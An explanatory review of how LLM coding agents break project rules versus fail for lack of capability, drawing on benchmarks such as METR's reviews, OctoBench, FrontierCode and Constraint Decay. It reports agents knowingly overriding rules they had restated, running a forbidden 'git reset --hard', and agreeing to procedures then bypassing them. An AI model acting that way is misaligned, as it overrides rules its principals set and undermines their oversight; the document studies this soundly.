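# Reliability of LLM coding agents in professional software engineering: failing to follow the rules versus being unable to do the task

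## Being able to do the work and keeping to the rules

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete a task. Any change to a professional software project, whoever writes it, must leave the software working and follow the project's development rules. A coding agent can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a button to a company's website so that customers can download invoices as PDFs. The project's written rules allow only libraries from an approved list and forbid user-interface code from importing anything in the database layer. The agent installs a popular PDF library that is not on the list, then writes a function behind the button that queries the invoice table directly. The button works and the test suite passes. But the company now ships a library whose licence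 and security nobody has reviewed, and the next engineer who changes the invoice table may break the website without knowing why. We can't tell from the finished button whether the agent could have built it within the rules.

### How a coding agent receives its rules

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), supplies its tools, instructions and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists files. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. Because both parts affect the outcome, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals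 for AI agents* treats any evaluation of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together.

Every pass through this cycle makes the prompt longer, and a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. When a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a step called compaction.

Many projects state their rules in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads when an agent starts work. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such files. Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code describes the content of these files as "context, not enforced configuration". The harness passes the text to the model as a message, which does not force the model to follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al.,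 2026) found that agents never respected 37.3% of the instructions checked in the study.

The rules at issue fall into three kinds: coding standards, architecture and approved tooling. Sharma uses nearly the same division and takes an example of each from the instruction file of Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code:

- A coding standard tells authors to leave out the parentheses around a lone parameter in a certain kind of function.
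- An architectural rule arranges the code in layers, so a general helper for file paths belongs in the foundation layer even if its only caller sits higher up.
- A tooling rule forbids the command `npm run compile`, because the project compiles its code through a separate process that watches for changes.

Code can still run correctly when it breaks the first two rules, or when the agent used the forbidden command while producing it. Sharma built these scenarios as illustrations after probing an agent in conversation. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a recorded case in which an agent's patch to Django, a framework for building websites, passed the entire test suite but used `assertTrue` for a Boolean check where the project's documentation requires `assertIs`.

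Architectural breaches tend to do more harm than a small breach like that one, because later code builds on them, so some teams enforce architectural rules with software. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, all written by agents, in which each business area has a fixed set of layers. Custom static checks, which inspect source code without running it, reject any dependency in a direction the design does not permit.

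### Task capability and governance deficiency

Task capability is the ability to produce the required working result under stated conditions. These include the model, the harness, the tools and the time allowed, and changing any of them can change whether an agent can do the task.

Governance deficiency is an agent's failure to reliably follow mandatory rules that it is able to follow. The term describes the agent's behaviour, not a company's policies. A rule is mandatory if it applies whether or not the tests check it. This excludes advice and unwritten expectations. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang gives the example of a command-line calculator. A senior engineer who knew that the company planned to release it would add automated tests without being asked. An agent that adds none may lack judgement or context, but it has not broken a rule.

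Reliability is measured as a rate over repeated trials, since any agent may slip once. The usual measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of applicable cases in which the agent followed the rule. If the agent made no commit in a run, for example, a rule about commit messages should neither raise nor lower the rate. Dang and colleagues wrote small programs that check each rule and return one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or not applicable.

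"Governance deficiency" is not a settled term. The closest published wording is in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, where Yang, He and Zhou (2026) write that their results separate "a governance gap from a capability gap". *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses its title phrase for assistants that agree to a procedure and then bypass it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes an "access–compliance gap", in which an agent receives a stored correction from its user but produces work that violates it. Elsewhere, "governance" means the controls that people place around agents, which can be excellent even when the agent itself has a governance deficiency. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, applies the word to permissions, audit logs and approval gates, and Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, applies it to a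 project's gates, contracts and recorded decisions.

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026) calls following engineering constraints a "distinct capability dimension". On that view, keeping to the rules is a skill, and a low score means the agent is weak at it. The definition of governance deficiency also requires evidence that the agent could have complied. Safety researchers make a similar distinction, set out in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), between capability, meaning what a model can do, and propensity, meaning what it tends to choose. A compliance score alone cannot show whether an agent was unable to follow the rules or could have followed them but didn't.

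### An early form of the distinction

OpenAI researchers also needed to distinguish lack of skill from other faults in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the original Codex, a model that completed programs. (OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding agent.) They wanted to identify faults that would persist or worsen as models became more capable.

Their definition concerns a model that outputs B where the user would prefer A. The model counts as misaligned with the user's intent if it meets two conditions:

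1. It is capable of outputting A instead.
2. It is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

"Capable" includes latent ability. A model counts as capable if careful prompting or further training on a small amount of data brings the behaviour out, or if the model succeeds at another task that requires the ability.

To apply the definition, the researchers placed three worked examples before each of 158 short programming problems, using either correct solutions or ones with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Because the same model did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could have written the better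 code but did not.

The researchers disclose two weaknesses in the argument. The second condition depends on their untested assumption that a little training would teach the model to recognise the instruction. Another possible explanation is that unfamiliar input left the model unable to write good code in that setting. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since the public code in the training data contains many similar bugs.

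An old codebase full of shortcuts puts a coding agent today in roughly the position Codex was in after the buggy examples. Lopopolo reports that OpenAI's agent copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. *The Compliance Gap*, a modern test of the first condition, instructed six models to open files one at a time. None complied under the default wording, but compliance rose to 75% when the experimenters removed the tools for delegating the work. So the models were mostly able to follow the procedure, but departed from it when a shortcut was available.

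### Four causes of a broken rule

The invoice button, with its unapproved library and its forbidden import, could have at least four histories.

**The agent could not satisfy the rule.** Perhaps no approved library produces PDFs, or the permitted way to get the invoice data requires a redesign that the model can't do. The breach then comes from a limit on task capability or a fault in the rule. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluations, when the strongest models score zero over many trials, the task itself is most often broken. The guide recommends a reference solution, which is a known answer that passes every check. Similarly, someone should build the button within the rules once before anyone calls the agent incapable. If a solution exists, a stronger model or a smaller task may help; otherwise, the project has to change the rule or extend the list of approved libraries.

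**The agent never read the rule.** Ordinary configuration details can cause this discovery failure. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads an instruction file in a subdirectory only after the agent opens or edits another file there. By default it also skips AGENTS.md if the project has a CLAUDE.md. The agent cannot read rules that exist only in chat threads or colleagues' heads. In the runs Yang and colleagues examined, the agent had never opened the relevant policy file in 242 of 248 violations. The remedy is to put the rule where the harness will load it and confirm that it loaded. A better model is a poor substitute because, as Gholinejad argues, even a very capable agent cannot infer a decision that left no trace in the code.

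Responsibility for a discovery failure depends on whether the agent had access to the rule. The agent is at fault if the rule was in the repository and it had the means to open it. If the rule existed only in a chat thread, the agent could hardly have followed it, and the fault lies with the project.

**The agent lost the rule.** It may have read the rule at the start of a long session and worked without it later. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but a rule that a developer typed only into the conversation can disappear. Moving the rule into that file solves the problem. A harder case is when the rule is still in the context window, among thousands of lines of code and command output. Sharma attributes some violations to this crowding. The log will then show the rule in context throughout, and the main sign of loss is that the agent followed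 the rule early in the session and broke it later.

**Agents can break rules they have read.** *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, gives unusually direct evidence of this. In 99.1% of 1,016 violations, an automated check found that the rule's text had appeared in the output of a tool the agent used. A closer examination of 98 sampled violations found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often overrode the rule for the sake of the user's goal. These figures and those of Yang and colleagues point to opposite causes for failures that would look the same in a compliance score alone.

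Clearer wording or better placement can do little for an agent that has already restated the rule correctly, so the control has to sit outside the model. Anthropic's documentation recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every commit, regardless of the model's output. Sharma's ContextCov similarly turns written rules into automatic checks that block forbidden commands and report violations to the agent. On 300 programming tasks, it reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the written instructions.

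A remedy for the wrong cause can waste effort or do harm. Blocking a forbidden import doesn't help if there is no permitted alternative, because the agent will keep running into the block until it gives up or finds a way around it. Putting the rules where agents will see them also has limits. When Dang and colleagues gave agents a single file with all the project's policies and told them to read it, compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, but the agents still violated roughly a third of the applicable policies.

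### One hundred tasks in a two-by-two table

Suppose the company gives its agent 100 tasks and records, for each one, whether the software works and whether the change followed every mandatory rule that applied. The numbers are invented.

| | Followed every rule | Broke at least one rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Not working** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

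The agent would score 80% on a benchmark that only runs the tests. Of the 80 working solutions, 40 followed the rules, a compliance rate of 50%, so the company can use 40 of the 100 changes as they stand. Its tests will stop the 20 changes that do not work, but the 40 that work and break a rule will pass unnoticed unless someone also checks whether they follow the rules.

Greater capability alone would not fix this. If a new model raised the test score from 80% to 90% but still followed the rules in only 50% of its working solutions, the company would get 45 usable changes per 100 instead of 40, but the number of working changes that break the rules would also rise from 40 to 45. If the old model kept its 80% test score but followed the rules in 90% of its working solutions, 72 changes per 100 would be usable.

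Measured results can closely resemble the invented ones. Dang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 in a minimal harness. On average, the models resolved 81.7% of the tasks and complied with 55.7% of the applicable policies. However, the second figure is a percentage of policies, while the table gives percentages of tasks, and this makes a large difference when many rules apply at once. An agent that follows each of seven rules 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all seven in only about 48% of tasks (0.9^7). Zhu and colleagues report both kinds of figure. The strongest system they tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, met 70.1% of individual constraints but passed every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks.

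Results for changes that follow the rules but don't work also need caution, because an agent that gives up early and writes almost nothing will break very few rules. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without submitting anything in projects that ban AI contributions. The researchers did not count those runs as compliant, because the agent had failed or abandoned the task in every one and never cited the ban.

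The 40 working changes that broke a rule also cannot be counted as 40 cases of governance deficiency, since any of the four causes may explain them. The company could rerun those tasks with the broken rule stated in the request. If the agent then produced working, compliant software in 30 of them, it would have shown that it could follow the rule in those 30. The other ten would remain unresolved until someone established that a compliant solution exists.

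## Benchmarks that score the rules as well as the result

Most coding benchmarks only run tests on the finished software, so the invoice button would get full marks. Since 2025, several groups have tried to grade the rest of the work. Some judge whether a project could accept the agent's change, and others check the agent's actions against a list of written instructions. Both approaches find faults that tests miss. But a change can be unacceptable without breaking any rule, either because the agent lacked the skill to do better or because the reviewer wanted something that nobody wrote down.

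### METR's reviews of whether a project could merge the change

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. For each task, the developer who made the original change had also written tests, which the agent could not see.

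The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then picked one run per task and reviewed 15 of these by hand. They asked whether the project could merge the change, meaning accept it into its code, without substantial further work. None of the 15 qualified, although four had passed every test. The reviewers recorded five types of fault:

| Fault | Among the 4 changes that passed the tests | Among the 11 that failed |
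|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed any |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing changes fit to merge, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task.

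The linting problems come closest to broken rules, because the agent's prompt told it to run any linting steps in the repository. Three of the four passing changes had linting problems anyway. The counts do not show whether the agent skipped the linter or ran it and left the problems unfixed.

The other categories are harder to interpret. One change that passed the tests added a function that slices text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version worked, but it was longer than necessary, included redundant type checks and didn't use the library's existing function for counting visible characters. The project's maintainers might well object to all of that. But unless the project has a written rule about reusing its own functions, their objection would be about the agent's skill or an unstated preference.

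Four passing changes are also a very small sample, all from one model, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. METR (2026) addressed these weaknesses in a follow-up published in March. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

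The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than under the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

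In the human baseline, the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Those changes had presumably met the projects' rules at the time, so many of these rejections must come from differences of taste, changed standards or the artificial conditions of the review. Some rejections of agents' work will have the same causes, so a rejection alone doesn't prove that an agent broke the rules.

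The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The last category combines verbose code with failure to follow the repository's standards, so it can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

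In the later study, the changes averaged about 17 lines, against more than 500 in the earlier one, and METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The difference between no mergeable changes and about half therefore should not be read as progress. METR also says it is not claiming a capability limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. If so, much of the gap reflects things the agents could have done but did not do unprompted.

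### OctoBench: a checklist for every task

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks agents against their written instructions, whereas a maintainer's verdict does not show which instruction, if any, the agent broke. The benchmark has 217 tasks in 34 packaged software environments and runs them in three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. The tasks come with 7,098 yes-or-no checklist items in total, about 33 per task.

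The agent receives instructions from seven sources. Every task has a user request and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before the conversation. Just over half the tasks include a project instruction file. The other four sources are reminders inserted by the harness, tool definitions, saved notes from earlier work, and "skills", which are documents that describe how to do a particular kind of job.

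Annotators wrote 72 tasks by hand, used a model to expand the set to 217 and checked samples of the expanded set. Each task had to trigger the intended instructions, allow an unambiguous verdict and be feasible for a capable agent. The annotators also removed contradictions between instructions. These steps make it less likely that a rule was impossible to satisfy, but the annotators' judgement is weaker evidence than a worked solution that passes every item.

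To write the checklists, Ding and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then proposed items from the records of those attempts and merged duplicates. People reviewed the lists with help from a model. Two annotators later audited a sample of the items and found that more than 95% were clear, based on evidence and answerable with yes or no.

Scoring an agent takes four steps:

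1. A program placed between the harness and the model stores every request and every reply, including the model's requests to run tools.
2. Software joins these logs into one transcript and shortens very long outputs.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and decides, for each item, whether the agent met it. An item drops out if its condition never arose.
4. Two other judge models do the same, and the final score is the average of the three.

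For the invoice button, this type of checklist might cover whether the agent added the button, used only approved libraries, kept database imports out of the interface code and ran the tests.

A companion set has 32 tasks, each containing one deliberate contradiction. In one, the system prompt absolutely forbids the command `git reset --hard`, which can destroy uncommitted work, but the user asks the agent to run it to undo the last three commits. The check is whether the agent ran the command. Gemini 3 Pro inspected the repository, refused and offered three safer alternatives. Doubao-Seed-1.8 set the uncommitted work aside, checked the repository's status and then ran the command. Six of the eight models never ran it. ChatGLM-4.6 always did, sometimes after steps that looked like precautions.

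A test of the finished repository would have favoured the agents that broke the prohibition, because they delivered what the user had asked for. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain why they broke it, since not running a command takes no technical ability. But Ding and colleagues did not tell the models which source took priority when instructions conflicted. The result shows which source each model followed, and a project would need to set that priority before counting a model's choice as a violation.

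Ding and colleagues calculated two scores on the 217 tasks without contradictions. The per-item score is the share of applicable items that the agent met, averaged over tasks. The whole-list score is the share of tasks in which the agent met every applicable item.

| Model | Items met | Whole list met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
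| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 12.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

The difference between the columns is large, but it would be larger if Claude Opus 4.5 had missed items independently of one another. The model would then have completed a list of 33 items in fewer than 1% of tasks (0.856^33 ≈ 0.006), not 28%. The misses must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks or certain instructions.

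The OctoBench results by source suggest that models break rules from the system prompt more often than rules from the project's instruction file. In Droid, the models met every item from the instruction file in 64% to 98% of tasks, but every item from the system prompt in only 15% to 67%. In Kilo, the ranges were 72% to 92% for the instruction file and 6% to 37% for the system prompt. Every model also met a higher share of individual items from the instruction file, so the length of the lists cannot fully explain the gap. The system prompts contain many rules about language, tone and formatting, such as a ban on emoji. A model that rarely met every item may therefore have followed the project's coding standards quite well and broken rules about how to address the user.

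Agents also had trouble following skills. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 met all the skill items in 58% of tasks and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12%. A harness may load a skill document only when the agent calls for it, so agents could have missed some items because they never loaded the document. The harness supplies the text of most other sources, unlike in tests where agents must find a project's contribution rules on their own.

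Ding and colleagues calculate two scores from the same checklist, one counted leniently and the other strictly. About 79% of the items concern compliance with formats, styles and policies, 12.5% check whether the agent wrote the required code, and the rest cover matters such as testing and correct explanations. Ding and colleagues describe their results as a gap between solving the task and following the rules, but the scores do not measure that gap because each combines both kinds of item. An agent can fail the whole checklist because its code is incomplete. Without a separate score for working software, the changes cannot be sorted by both whether they work and whether they comply. The scores also do not show the effect of adding rules to a fixed task, which experiments on backend development have measured by varying the number of structural rules.

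Ding and colleagues ran a further experiment that gives better evidence about ability. They took Claude Code runs in which the agent had met only part of the list, turned the failed items into explicit error messages and added them to the user's request. The whole-list score rose from 21% to 38% for ChatGLM-4.6 and from 38% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax-M2.1 gained 12 and 10 percentage points. The models could evidently follow some of the instructions they had broken, though part of the gain may come from having another attempt. More than half the tasks still did not meet the whole list. Ding and colleagues attribute the remaining failures of Claude Opus 4.5 to deep logical flaws, which would mean the model was unable to do those tasks, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

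The harness also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the whole list in 17% of tasks in Claude Code and 4% in Kilo, but the tasks differed between the two, so the harness explains only part of the gap. Except for Claude Opus 4.5, models also tended to score lower as the number of turns rose, though this may be because tasks that take more turns are harder.

### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

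OctoBench tested models from late 2025. Current models have scores on FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks based on their own repositories, spending more than 40 hours on each, and defined what a change would need before they would merge it. The agent receives a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style.

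Each grading criterion is either a blocker, which would stop a maintainer from merging the change, or a non-blocker, which affects only the score. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The criteria cover six areas, and only some of them concern rules:

| Area | How FrontierCode grades it | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
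| Behaviour | Runs tests, which a model may adapt to fit a valid but different solution | Correctness |
| Damage to existing features | Runs commands that must finish without an error | Correctness |
| Build, lint and style checks | Runs the project's own checks | Written rules |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail | Correctness, plus any written duty to add tests |
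| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the agent may change | Restraint, which may or may not be written down |
| Code quality | A model compares the change with the maintainer's criterion | Conventions, design and readability |

The last two rows cause most of the difficulty, as an example from Lu and colleagues shows. The task was to add a function named `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ project called jsonschema and use it for every warning message in the code. Some warnings run over several lines. For these, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had marked correct use of the function for all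 lines as a blocker, so the change scored zero.

The failure looks more like a lapse in design judgement, or an expectation the maintainer had not fully spelled out, than a refusal to follow a clear instruction. It could count as a broken rule, since the task said to use the function in every instance. But the instruction described messages that begin with "warning:", and the model used the function at the start of each one. The instruction did not make clear whether the later lines count as separate uses.

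Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, relies more on such expectations. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. It also places more weight on "thoroughness", meaning correctness conditions that an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent should fix it in both places.

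A thoroughness failure is a failure of correctness, but it can still arise from an unstated requirement. One task in METR's 2025 study was to make Hypothesis support a new way of naming types in Python. The agent made the basic case work but ignored any custom settings users had registered for such names, so two hidden tests failed. The issue didn't mention custom settings, and the only clue was a maintainer's comment that the feature should work much like an existing one. METR fairly counted this as missing core functionality, but the agent would have had to study the existing feature to learn what was required.

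Hidden requirements of this sort are common in benchmarks drawn from real projects. OpenAI's analysis of flawed coding benchmarks notes that issues and code changes were written for people who could discuss them at length. The tests that accompany a change may be too strict because their author wanted to check one particular solution. To guard against this, FrontierCode has each task's author write a valid alternative solution, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. This protects agents from arbitrary criteria, but it does not put reasonable unstated expectations in writing.

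At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 26.3% and Kimi K3 17.7%. Because no single attempt can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker. The proportion is probably higher, since most acceptable changes will lose some points on non-blockers.

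The models were much closer together on version 1.1, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 44.2%. That gap of about 10 points grew to almost 28 on version 2.0. Version 2.0 has larger tasks, more blockers and more demanding unstated requirements, and the combined score does not separate the effects of these changes, so the wider gap does not establish that weaker models are worse at following rules. Cognition lists reuse of existing code and adherence to repository conventions among the "unstated constraints" that the benchmark is meant to capture. FrontierCode therefore gives a good indication of how much of an agent's work a maintainer can accept, but its headline score does not measure how often agents follow the rules.

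### Sorting failures by their cause

Another approach is to work out why each failure happened. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, did this for agents that built whole programs. They chose 50 recent Python projects, wrote a requirements document for each and asked agents to build the software from that document alone. A separate agent adapted the original project's tests to the new code. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the program against each requirement three times, and a requirement counted as met only if all three verdicts agreed.

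The best arrangement, in which one agent wrote the code and a second tested it, met 53.5% of the requirements using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zeng and colleagues then randomly sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from that model's runs. A language model suggested a cause for each failure based on the record of the run, and people corrected its suggestions.

| Cause | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
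| It misunderstood the requirement | 22.2% |
| The feature depended on another that had already failed | 21.0% |
| The agent handled only the simplest case | 12.5% |
| It tested its own work too weakly | 5.7% |
| An early design decision ruled out a correct solution | 5.6% |
| The technical difficulty was too great | 3.2% |
| The agent lost track of information or planned work | 1.9% |

The 3.2% figure covers only cases where the agent could not overcome the technical complexity of a requirement. (The paper's discussion gives 5.6% instead, which matches the figure for design decisions and may be a slip.) Misreading a specification and choosing an unworkable design are labelled separately, although reading specifications and designing software are both part of the ability to produce a working program. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents almost never fail for lack of ability, since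 an agent that misunderstood a requirement might have been unable to meet it anyway.

The 21% of failures that followed from earlier ones make the share caused by technical difficulty more uncertain. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a few technical failures may have caused many of them. If technical difficulty caused all of them, its share would rise from 3.2% to 24.2%. The cause labels are also less certain than the verdicts on whether a requirement was met. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human experts on those verdicts 76% to 84% of the time, but that check did not cover the causes.

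Most of the requirements also describe what the program should do, so failing one is not the same as breaking a rule about how to build it. A second classification of the same sample, by type of defect, gives the closest equivalent to rule-breaking. In 10.4% of cases, the agent violated a required interface or structure, for example by making a class inherit from the wrong parent. Even in these cases, one cannot tell from the defect alone whether the agent missed, misunderstood or disregarded the requirement.

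Repeated runs show more about what the agents could do. Zeng and colleagues ran the best setup three times on the same projects. The agents met 796 requirements in all three runs and another 526 in only one. Inability is a poor explanation for the two failures on each of those 526, because the same model with the same tools succeeded in the other run.

When Zeng and colleagues added a third agent at the start to write a design document, the share of requirements met fell from 53.5% to 32.8% with the same model. They suspect that the coding agent missed some requirements because it followed the design even where the design departed from the original requirements, which the agent still had.

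## Building backends under architecture and database rules

To learn whether rules make a job harder, researchers have to give agents the same job with and without them, which a benchmark with fixed rules doesn't do. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) makes this comparison for backends, the parts of applications that run on a server, store data and answer requests from websites or phone apps. As the rules accumulated, the agents' software worked much less well, but the agents rarely broke the rules that the researchers could check.

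### One backend, ten sets of rules

In 80 of the tasks, the agent started with an empty directory and built the backend of Conduit, an example blogging site where people write articles, comment on them and follow one another. The site sends requests to its backend through an API with 19 endpoints, or addresses that accept requests. The prompt included about 500 lines of OpenAPI, a standard format for describing APIs, so the required behaviour was the same every time.

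Each prompt also named one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries that handle the routine parts of receiving and answering requests. Flask, Django, FastAPI and aiohttp are for Python, while Express, Koa, Fastify and Hono are for JavaScript. On top of the framework, the prompt could add up to three structural rules:

- The architecture rule divides the code into four layers, each in its own directory. They cover web requests, business logic, access to stored data, and the data objects themselves. Each layer may depend only on the layer below it.
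- The database rule requires either SQLite, which keeps the data in a file, or PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server.
- The library rule requires an object-relational mapper (ORM), which lets a program handle database records as ordinary objects in its own code instead of writing queries in the database language SQL. The required ORM was SQLAlchemy for Python and Sequelize for JavaScript.

An ORM needs a database, which leaves ten valid combinations for each framework. The levels L0 to L3 count the structural rules in force:

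| Level | Structural rules | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 8 |
| L1 | Architecture or database | 24 |
| L2 | Architecture and database, or database and ORM | 32 |
| L3 | All three | 16 |

The prompt spelled out every rule and introduced each with the word "MUST", so lack of access could not explain a missed rule. The experiment covered seven models and two harnesses, OpenHands and the much simpler Mini-SWE-Agent.

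### Testing behaviour and structure separately

The behavioural tests start the server, send it 32 requests in a fixed order and check 291 assertions about the replies, without inspecting the code. One assertion might check that a count of favourites is a whole number, and another that an article's status changes after a user marks it as a favourite. A run's score is the percentage of assertions that pass.

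Later requests reuse the login token and the articles that earlier requests created. A single fault in the login code can therefore make a large part of the list fail, so a score of 50% does not mean that half the code is wrong.

Three static checks, which the researchers call verifiers, then examine the code that the agent wrote:

- The architecture verifier requires at least three of the four layers to exist as directories, and it rejects any import from a lower layer to a higher one.
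- The database verifier looks for signs of the required database, such as a connection address, and for signs of the other one.
- The library verifier looks for the required ORM.

A run that failed any applicable verifier scored zero, however well the software worked. The prompt described the behavioural tests but didn't mention the verifiers, so an agent optimizing only for the described tests had a reason to ignore a rule that made them harder to pass.

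### How much the rules cost

Eight combinations of model and harness did reasonably well without structural rules (L0), with an average score of 78.1%. At L3, their average was about 30 percentage points lower, at 48.5%.

| Model | Harness | Tasks | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 16 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
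| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 80 | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 80 | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |

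Even the best configuration at L3, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, rarely produced a finished backend. It passed 78.6% of the assertions on average, but only 8.3% of its runs passed all of them.

GPT-5.2 lost 51 points by L2 but regained 21 when the prompt added the ORM rule. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming a library clarified how the program should access its data. But GPT-5.2 attempted only four tasks at each level, so chance could also explain much of the rebound.

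To save money, the researchers ran GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 on only 16 of the 80 tasks. The configurations ranked in much the same order on this subset as on the full set, but the subset results seem to exaggerate the fall. The four configurations in the table that ran all 80 tasks lost an average of 32 points on the full set and 43 on the subset. GPT-5-mini in OpenHands lost 14 points on the full set and 35 on the subset. GPT-5.2 might well have lost fewer than 30 points over all 80 tasks.

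The rules also differed greatly in cost. The researchers compared pairs of tasks that were identical except for one rule:

| Added rule | Average change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 |
| SQLite | −14.3 |
| Layered architecture | −9.1 |
| SQLAlchemy | −1.5 |
| Sequelize | −0.6 |

The last two changes are smaller than their margins of error, so most of the decline comes from the database requirement. That requirement adds work as well as restricting how the agent does the task. Without it, an agent can keep every article in the program's memory and never write a query.

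The architecture rule is closer to the import ban that the agent broke when it built the invoice button, and it lowered scores by 9 points on average. Its effect varied by model. In the 16-task subset, GPT-5.2 lost 29 points at L1, which adds only the architecture rule, while MiniMax-M2.5 gained slightly in both harnesses.

### Frameworks and the causes of failure

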